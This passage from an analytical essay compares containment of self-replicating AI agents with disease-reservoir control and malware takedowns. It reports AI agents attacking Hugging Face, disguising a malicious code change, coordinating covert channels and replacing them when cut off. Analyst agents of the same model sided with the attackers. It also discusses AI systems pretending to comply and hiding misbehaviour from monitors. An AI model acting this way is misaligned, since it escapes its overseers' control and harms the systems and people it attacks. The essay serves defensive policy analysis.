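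An agent that reads messages from strangers, holds passwords for many systems and writes to channels that other agents read is much more likely to become a host. The agents on the message board had this exposure and access, and they gained more access over time. They also occasionally restrained one another. When one asked the board whether it could email a researcher from a compromised account, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But the agent that objected was probably also taking part in the attack.

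Adding defenders helps only if they fail in different ways. If a reviewer misses one harmful message in 100, a second reviewer whose mistakes are independent would reduce that to one in 10,000. A second copy of the same model might miss the same messages.

Wijk and colleagues faced this problem in their investigation. People could not have read all the material in six days, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. These analyst agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine one. When the investigators asked another to check, it suggested that the behaviour might be less concerning because it had been approved on the message board. The investigators found no sign of deliberate lying, but could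 not rule out that reading the records had made the analyst agents more likely to side with the attackers.

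## Which containment measures work while a reservoir remains

Vets and public health workers have long dealt with diseases that keep coming back from a reservoir. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon et al., 2002) divides their methods into three groups. Target control protects the population of concern directly, for example by vaccinating people against yellow fever, which also circulates in monkeys. Blocking prevents the infection from passing from the reservoir to the target, for example by putting game fences between buffalo and cattle. Reservoir control reduces the infection at its source by vaccinating, treating or killing the animals that maintain it.

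Target control requires the least knowledge. A yellow fever vaccine, for example, works whichever monkeys carry the virus. To build a useful fence, people must know which animals infect the target. To control a reservoir, they must also know which populations sustain the pathogen, and they have often been wrong about that.

### How much control is enough

If a measure reaches every host equally, it has to protect a share of 1 − 1/R0 to eliminate an infection. A measure that reaches only one kind of host needs a different figure, the type reproduction number, T. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2012), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, give the formula for two kinds of host. Let k11 be the number of new infections that one infected host of kind 1 causes among its own kind, and k22 the equivalent for kind 2. A host of kind 1 also infects k21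 hosts of kind 2, and a host of kind 2 infects k12 hosts of kind 1. If control applies only to kind 1:

T = k11 + k12 × k21 / (1 − k22)

The term k11 counts direct infections, and the rest of the formula counts infections that pass through kind 2. Each infected host of kind 2 starts a chain among its own kind with an average of 1 + k22 + k22² + … = 1/(1 − k22) members, each of which can then infect hosts of kind 1.

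Suppose that k11 is 0.5, k12 × k21 is 0.6 and k22 is 0.8. Neither kind of host could sustain the infection alone, but together they can. T is 0.5 + 0.6/0.2, or 3.5, so control has to protect 1 − 1/3.5 of kind 1, about 71 per cent. The necessary share rises quickly as kind 2 gets closer to sustaining the infection by itself:

| New infections within kind 2 per infected host (k22) | T | Share of kind 1 to protect |
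|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 85% |
| 0.95 | 12.5 | 92% |
| 1 or more | Not defined | No share is enough |

When k22 reaches 1, the infection persists in kind 2 even if every host of kind 1 is immune.

Controlling both kinds at once is much easier. With k22 at 0.8, R0 for the whole system is only 1.44, so protecting about 31 per cent of each kind would eliminate the infection, whereas protecting kind 2 alone would take 50 per cent. Shuai and colleagues also derived how much transmission between the two kinds must be blocked. With the same numbers, a one-way barrier has to stop 83 per cent of the infections that would cross it, and a two-way barrier has to stop 59 per cent in each direction. Blocking can eliminate the infection only if neither kind of host can sustain it alone.

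### Protecting the target

Protecting a target population can save it even where the disease cannot be eliminated. The animal in the earlier examples has a birth rate of 0.5, an ordinary death rate of 0.3 and an extra death rate from infection of 1.5. With lifelong protection it has 1.67 young on average, compared with 0.28 if it is infected at birth. If 52 per cent of newborns are protected, newborns go on to have one young each on average, so the herd can maintain itself even if the reservoir infects all the others immediately. At the force of infection used earlier, 0.5 per year, protecting 23 per cent of newborns is enough to stop a small herd from dying out. The disease still kills unprotected animals, and people have to keep protecting each new generation.

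Removing infected members of the target is less reliable, and can fail even when the disease has no known reservoir, as with the contagious facial cancer of Tasmanian devils. *A systemic approach to assess the potential and risks of wildlife culling* (Miguel, Grosbois and colleagues, 2020) reports that catching and killing sick devils in a trial from 1999 to 2008 neither slowed the disease nor reduced its effect on the population.

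The frequency-dependent model suggests one reason. In the example where the herd shrank at a rate of 0.8 per year, suppose that people also remove infected animals at a rate of 0.5 per year. The infected share falls from two thirds to a half, but the removals add exactly as many deaths as the drop in infection prevents, so the herd keeps shrinking at 0.8 per year. It begins to recover only when the removal rate exceeds about 0.96, so about half the necessary effort would not slow the decline. Removal is harder still with real devils, because some avoid traps and the cancer develops so slowly that an infected devil may look healthy for months.

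For AI agents, target control means patching software, replacing weak passwords and making people harder to defraud. These measures work against an agent wherever it runs and whoever supplies its computing power. Some are already required by law. Since April 2024, Britain has banned default passwords that are the same on every device of a model. Such passwords have let botnets take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers. From September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of its product security requirements apply from December 2027.

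Neither law does much about equipment that people already own, including the cheap television boxes that made up much of the Kimwolf network. Patching doesn't give lifelong protection either, because it closes only known flaws. Attackers keep finding others, so defenders have to protect a patched computer again each time, as they would an animal whose immunity fades.

### Blocking the way from the reservoir

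A fence between buffalo and cattle can prevent foot-and-mouth disease in cattle even while the buffalo remain infected, but it has to stop every important carrier. Haydon and colleagues note that the virus persists in African buffalo, while impala may be an important source of infection for cattle. A fence that stopped buffalo but let impala through could leave cattle exposed to infection that began in the buffalo.

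During the 20th century, authorities in southern Africa tried a much more destructive barrier to protect cattle from trypanosomiasis, a disease that tsetse flies carry. They cleared wildlife from corridors around national parks. According to Miguel and colleagues, they killed about 660,000 animals of 36 species, including elephants and black rhinoceroses.

Conservationists in Hawaii are trying to block avian malaria by suppressing the mosquitoes that carry it. The birds are the reservoir, and nobody can vaccinate them all in a mountain forest. A partnership of government agencies and conservation groups began releasing male mosquitoes on Maui in November 2023 and later expanded to Kauai. The males do not bite, and they carry a strain of *Wolbachia* bacteria that is incompatible with the wild mosquitoes, so when they mate with wild females, the eggs do not hatch. By June 2025 the partnership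 had released more than 40 million males and had started dropping some of them from drones.

This is an impressive engineering result, but it doesn't measure the effect on malaria. The birds will benefit only if far fewer of them catch the disease. If birds with the same birth and death rates as the animal above face an infection rate of 1.0 per year, that rate would have to fall by 72 per cent to get below their limit of about 0.28. The mosquito population might not have to fall that far, because fewer mosquitoes would also mean fewer infected birds for them to bite. But mosquitoes can fly or drift back in from untreated lowlands, so the releases have to continue. Success may come too late for bird species that are already down to a few individuals.

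Computer networks have barriers too. Firewalls limit which machines can communicate, and companies test risky agents in isolated environments. Both are widely used, but the owner usually decides how strict they are. Rana and Singh propose making isolated execution and independent records of every risky action conditions for releasing powerful agents.

The usual weakness is a channel that the owner leaves open on purpose. The agents inside OpenAI exchanged messages through a store of software packages that they needed for their work. A barrier that stops 99 in 100 attacks through the main route will not help much if agents can pass freely through a service like that one. This makes the 83 per cent in the example above harder to reach than it sounds, because it refers to all transmission between two groups of machines, and defenders can only count the routes they know about.

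Barriers also need someone who controls at least one side. A company can block access to its own machines, but it cannot confine an agent running on someone else's. For the open internet, Reid and colleagues look instead to shared rules and public infrastructure.

### Finding and controlling the reservoir

People have slaughtered animals on a large scale because they misidentified a reservoir. In the 1950s, researchers found the parasite that causes Rhodesian sleeping sickness in a single bushbuck, a kind of antelope. Haydon and colleagues recount that this finding led people to assume wildlife was the main source of human infections, and to cull wild animals widely. Researchers did not identify cattle as a reservoir until 1966, and control programmes now treat cattle with drugs.

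A similar puzzle arose in Zimbabwe in the 1990s, when rabies increased in both dogs and jackals. Dogs could sustain the virus without jackals. Jackals accounted for over a quarter of confirmed animal cases, but this didn't show whether they could sustain it without dogs. In the formula, with dogs as kind 1 and jackals as kind 2, nobody knew whether k22 was below 1. If it was, vaccinating enough dogs would eliminate rabies from both species, but otherwise it would persist in jackals however many dogs were vaccinated. Haydon and colleagues proposed vaccinating dogs on a large scale and seeing whether jackal rabies disappeared. This is a sensible experiment because it would save lives whatever the result.

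Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and their relatives, is the most encouraging case. It also killed huge numbers of wildebeest and buffalo, but they caught it from cattle and could not sustain it on their own, contrary to what many people had assumed. The evidence came from around the Serengeti, where vets began vaccinating cattle in the 1950s. By the early 1960s the virus had vanished from the wildebeest, although nobody had vaccinated them, and their numbers rose from about 250,000 to 1.3 million by the late 1970s. Vaccinating cattle eventually eliminated rinderpest everywhere, and international agencies declared it eradicated in 2011.

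The campaign succeeded partly because one dose of the vaccine protected an animal for life, and partly because cattle have owners who want them healthy. Those owners suffered directly when their cattle were infected, whereas very few suppliers of computing power suffer directly when their machines host a harmful replicator.

### Why vaccinating usually beats killing

Killing hosts reduces their number but may not reduce contact among the survivors. Miguel and colleagues point out that indiscriminate culling should not lower the risk of infection if transmission is frequency-dependent. A vaccinated dog, however, stays in the population and receives bites that might otherwise have infected a susceptible dog.

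Rabies reached the Indonesian island of Flores in 1997. In response, the authorities killed dogs, including roughly 70 per cent of those in the district where the disease had arrived, but rabies was still on the island in 2002. People replaced dogs they had lost, often with puppies from elsewhere, and some moved their dogs to save them. Latin American countries relied mainly on mass vaccination instead. Human deaths from dog rabies there fell from about 300 a year in the early 1980s to a handful, and in 2019 Mexico became the first country officially recognized as having eliminated them.

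Vaccination works partly because dog rabies does not spread very fast. Most estimates of its R0 lie between 1 and 2, so protecting half the dogs should usually stop it. The World Health Organization recommends vaccinating 70 per cent, which leaves a margin for puppies born between campaigns. Miguel and colleagues report that European programmes to control rabies by reducing the number of foxes, which began in the 1960s, had limited success compared with vaccine that foxes swallow in bait.

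Culling can even spread a disease. British badgers carry bovine tuberculosis and can pass it to cattle. Between 1998 and 2005, scientists ran a randomised trial that killed about 11,000 badgers. Tuberculosis in cattle fell by about 23 per cent in areas where teams culled badgers every year, but rose by about 25 per cent on farms up to two kilometres outside those areas. It also rose in areas where teams culled badgers only near farms that already had an outbreak, and the government stopped that part of the trial early.

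The usual explanation is that culling broke up the badgers' social groups, so the survivors ranged further and met more badgers and cattle. The share of badgers with tuberculosis also rose in later culls. Statisticians still argue about how large the effects on cattle were, but if the figures are taken at face value, the net benefit depends heavily on the size of the culled area. Each culled area covered about 100 square kilometres. If it were a circle, a two-kilometre-wide strip around it would cover another 83. With cattle spread evenly, the harm in the strip would cancel nearly all the benefit inside, leaving a net reduction of about 1 per cent. For an area of 1,000 square kilometres, the net reduction would be about 14 per cent.

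Extensive culling has worked in some places. Australia eradicated bovine tuberculosis after almost eliminating feral water buffalo over large areas between 1976 and 1997. Miguel and colleagues note that no other wild species there was involved in spreading the disease. In the United States, a programme that tested deer and killed only the infected ones cost $38,000 for each infected animal found. Miguel and colleagues also warn that many culling programmes had no comparison area, so some of the apparent successes may have had other causes.

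### Guinea worm and a reservoir that appeared late

People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains tiny infected crustaceans. A worm up to a metre long later emerges through the skin, usually on the leg, and releases larvae if the person steps into water. There is no vaccine or effective drug. Health workers have relied on filtering drinking water through cloth, keeping patients away from ponds, and killing the crustaceans with chemicals. Human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024.

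In 2012, when eradication seemed close, health workers in Chad began finding Guinea worm in dogs. Infected dogs soon far outnumbered infected people. Ten years earlier, Haydon and colleagues had written that a reservoir often becomes important only after control within the target population has nearly succeeded, because until then its contribution is too small to notice.

The campaign then turned to the dogs. Villagers tie up infected animals until the worm has emerged, bury fish waste that dogs might eat, and receive rewards for reporting cases. Infections among animals in Chad fell from about 2,000 in 2019 to fewer than 300 in 2024. People can therefore control a reservoir without a vaccine or mass killing, if thousands of them keep at it for years. But the worm takes about a year to complete its life cycle, which gives the campaign time to find each case. An AI agent that copies itself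 in under three hours, as one did in a test, would not give people that time.

Companies could make the same late discovery if they removed most harmful agents from rented servers and only then found that enough remained on private hardware to restart the spread.

### Cutting off computing power and money

Hosting companies, model providers and payment services can all act against a reservoir of computing power. They differ in how much they can see and in what the law requires of them.

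| Measure | Status | Effect on an open-weight model on private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts that misuse a company's model | In use at leading AI companies | None |
| Identity checks before access to some advanced models | In use at some companies | None |
| Removing illegal activity from rented servers after a report | Required in the EU | None, unless the agent also rents servers |
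| Identity checks for customers of hosting companies | Required in India; proposed in the US in 2024 | None, unless the agent also rents servers |
| Identity checks by banks and many cryptocurrency exchanges | Required in most countries | Limits what the agent can earn and spend |
| Ban on agents obtaining cloud computing by themselves | Proposed | Hard to enforce |
| Signed agents whose permission to run can be withdrawn | Proposed | Works only where other machines reject unsigned agents |

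EU law requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports, but not to search for such content, so an agent that nobody reports can stay. Identity checks would make it harder for an agent to open a new account after losing one. India has required cloud companies to record customers' verified names and addresses since 2022. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers in January 2024, but the proposal had not become binding by the end of 2025. OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document since April 2025 before giving them access to some advanced models.

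All these checks identify a person, but an agent may have someone willing to sign up for it, or it may use stolen documents or an account that somebody else opened honestly. Identity checks make each new account harder to get and help police find accomplices, but they don't show who or what operates the account afterwards.

Payment rules could matter more because they can make a supplier lose money when harm rises. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per case, with the sending and receiving companies splitting the cost. A bank that serves fraudsters therefore pays for part of the damage, while a hosting company usually doesn't. Making hosting companies liable in the same way would recreate some of the feedback that protects a parasite's only host, but it would also push them to turn away legitimate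 customers who look risky.

Rana and Singh propose that developers of powerful agents keep records of each system's ancestry, covering its instructions, memory, tools and any models merged into it. With such records, investigators who found one harmful agent could trace its relatives, as health workers trace a patient's contacts. Harmful agents would not keep the records themselves, but a company could still find out which of its systems they came from.

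According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that central human control over AI reproduction should be "absolute and complete". That is no longer possible for models whose weights are public. In the formula for T, kind 1 can represent agents on machines whose suppliers enforce the rules, and kind 2 agents on private hardware. If each agent on private hardware leads to 0.8 more there on average, suppliers can still eliminate the whole population by preventing 71 per cent of the infections on their machines. If each leads to one or more, suppliers can protect their own machines and customers but cannot eliminate the agents.

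Nobody has measured this number, and it probably varies widely with the skill of the agent and the number of people willing to run it. Arrests and seizures lower it, and so does hardening, since an agent that cannot break into new machines has to rely on volunteers. An agent with no access to rented computing power or regulated payments would probably also grow more slowly. For these reasons the measures work better together than the gaps in the table suggest, just as protecting 31 per cent of both kinds of host did as much as protecting 71 per cent of one.

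An emergency shutdown, in which governments order data centres or whole networks to disconnect, could reach further. The main obstacle would be the harm to everyone else who uses them. A government will give that order sooner if hospitals, food suppliers and power companies can manage for some days without outside computing. Preparing them is therefore a containment measure, although it does nothing to the agents until a government orders a shutdown.

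### What the malware record shows

Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI. The history of the Emotet malware family both supports and complicates his view that defenders contain such threats.

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. It spread through emails, many of which looked like replies to real conversations because they used messages from an earlier victim's mailbox. Its operators later sold access to the infected machines to other criminals. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That month, police seized the servers that controlled the network and redirected infected machines to police servers. In April, they used this connection to remove the program.

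By November 2021 Emotet was back, because its operators, or people with their code, had installed it on machines that already carried TrickBot, another malware family. Emotet had earlier helped to distribute TrickBot, so each network had served as a reservoir for the other. The police had cleared the Emotet network almost completely, but the infection returned from the TrickBot network they had left. Still, the new Emotet network was much smaller than the old one. In March 2022 security researchers counted about 130,000 infected machines.

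The Emotet takedown gave ten months of relief and probably prevented a great deal of crime. Neither Emotet nor worse outbreaks came close to destroying the internet, let alone society. NotPetya, which spread from Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage according to a US government estimate, but the companies it hit were mostly working again within weeks. Boudry is therefore right on the narrow point that decades of malware have brought no catastrophe.

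The lack of a catastrophe so far rules out a high annual risk fairly well, but not a risk of 1 or 2 per cent. The first virus for IBM personal computers appeared in 1986. If the annual risk of a catastrophe had been 7 per cent, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of 40 years without one.

Emotet was also at least partly domesticated under Boudry's distinction, which counts AI that criminals breed as domesticated. It copied itself, but its operators wrote the new versions, chose the targets and rebuilt the network. They wanted money, so they had good reason to keep victims' computers working and banks in business. Emotet's restraint may therefore reflect what its operators wanted, and a feral agent would have no operators.

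Police also stopped Emotet by finding the people running it and its central servers. If an agent had neither, police could still seize machines one at a time, but they might have no server from which to send all the copies a command to delete themselves.

### Does imperfect control breed evasion?

In a passage that Boudry quotes with approval, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any attempt to control evolving AI will select for the ability to escape control, "unless 100% efficient". They compare this to antibiotics, which have made resistant bacteria common.

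A model by two economists shows how the problem could arise. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, suppose that people restrict the copying of AI systems they judge to be selfish, and that they misjudge 10 per cent of them. Helping people costs a system 10 per cent of its growth. Pretending to help costs 15 per cent, and copying itself through channels that people do not control costs 20 per cent. Both of these tricks avoid the penalty entirely. The table gives each type's growth as a share of the maximum:

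| Share of copies that the penalty removes | Openly selfish | Truly compliant | Pretending | Escaping | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Openly selfish |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Truly compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Under a weak penalty, selfishness remains an advantage. A severe penalty removes so many compliant systems by mistake that pretending to comply works better than complying. With these figures, real compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of copies. Lo and Zhao cite a similar result from Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

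Better detection removes the upper limit. In the same equations, if people misjudged fewer than about 5.6 per cent of systems, compliance would win even under the most severe penalty. It would also win if the disadvantage of pretending were at least 19 per cent instead of 15. These results favour spending on accurate tests over harsher punishment. The numbers are illustrative, and the model favours pretenders by assuming they are never caught.

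The table also compares the types only with one another, so the most successful type can still be dying out. If an unrestricted system left 1.15 successors on average, one that gave up 15 per cent of those successors to look compliant would leave 0.98, and its numbers would slowly fall. To eliminate harmful agents, control has to bring every type, including those best at evasion, below an average of one successor per agent. That can be demanding, but it doesn't require stopping every copy.

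Vaccination against smallpox and rinderpest was never complete and went on for decades, yet neither virus evolved a way around it before dying out. Bacteria did evolve resistance to antibiotics, partly because people use the drugs to treat individual patients and animals while the bacteria go on multiplying elsewhere. So Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right about control that leaves a population growing or roughly steady, since evasive variants then have unlimited time to appear, but they overstate the risk of evasion when control makes the population shrink.

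Speed matters when the population is shrinking, because evasion needs new copies in which to arise. Suppose that no existing agent can evade a measure, but one new copy in 10,000 can, and that any such copy goes on to rebuild the population. If each agent leaves r successors on average and r is below 1, a population of N agents makes N × r/(1 − r) more copies before it dies out. The chance that at least one of them evades control is then:

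| Successors per agent under control (r) | Starting with 1,000 agents | Starting with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 11% |

Evasion has many more chances to arise during a slow decline than a fast one, but a late start can undo the benefit of speed. Fast control of 10,000 agents is about as risky as moderate control of 1,000, which supports preparing early. Müller and colleagues similarly argued in their reply to Boudry that scientists knew before COVID-19 how new animal viruses could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have narrowed those routes.

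Using several measures at once also helps, because a replicator that evades one is still vulnerable to the others. Single drugs against HIV usually failed within months or a few years as the virus became resistant. Since the mid-1990s, doctors have combined three drugs, which can suppress the virus for decades. If a replicator had a one in 10,000 chance of evading each of two unrelated measures, it would have a one in 100 million chance of evading both.

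AI agents may not rely on chance variation, though. An agent that loses its server can look for the reason and choose a provider with looser rules. The chance of evasion per copy could then be far higher than one in 10,000, and it could rise while defenders are still working. OpenAI's agents took only a day to replace a channel they had lost. Defenders would do better to prepare several measures in secret and apply them together, because agents can learn to overcome measures introduced one at a time.

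A company that runs every copy of a model can come close to this kind of control, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Hosting companies that act together can do something similar for rented servers. The warning about evasion applies most strongly to private hardware. If agents can sustain themselves there, they can keep sending copies against everyone else's defences, and the copies that get through show the rest which methods work.
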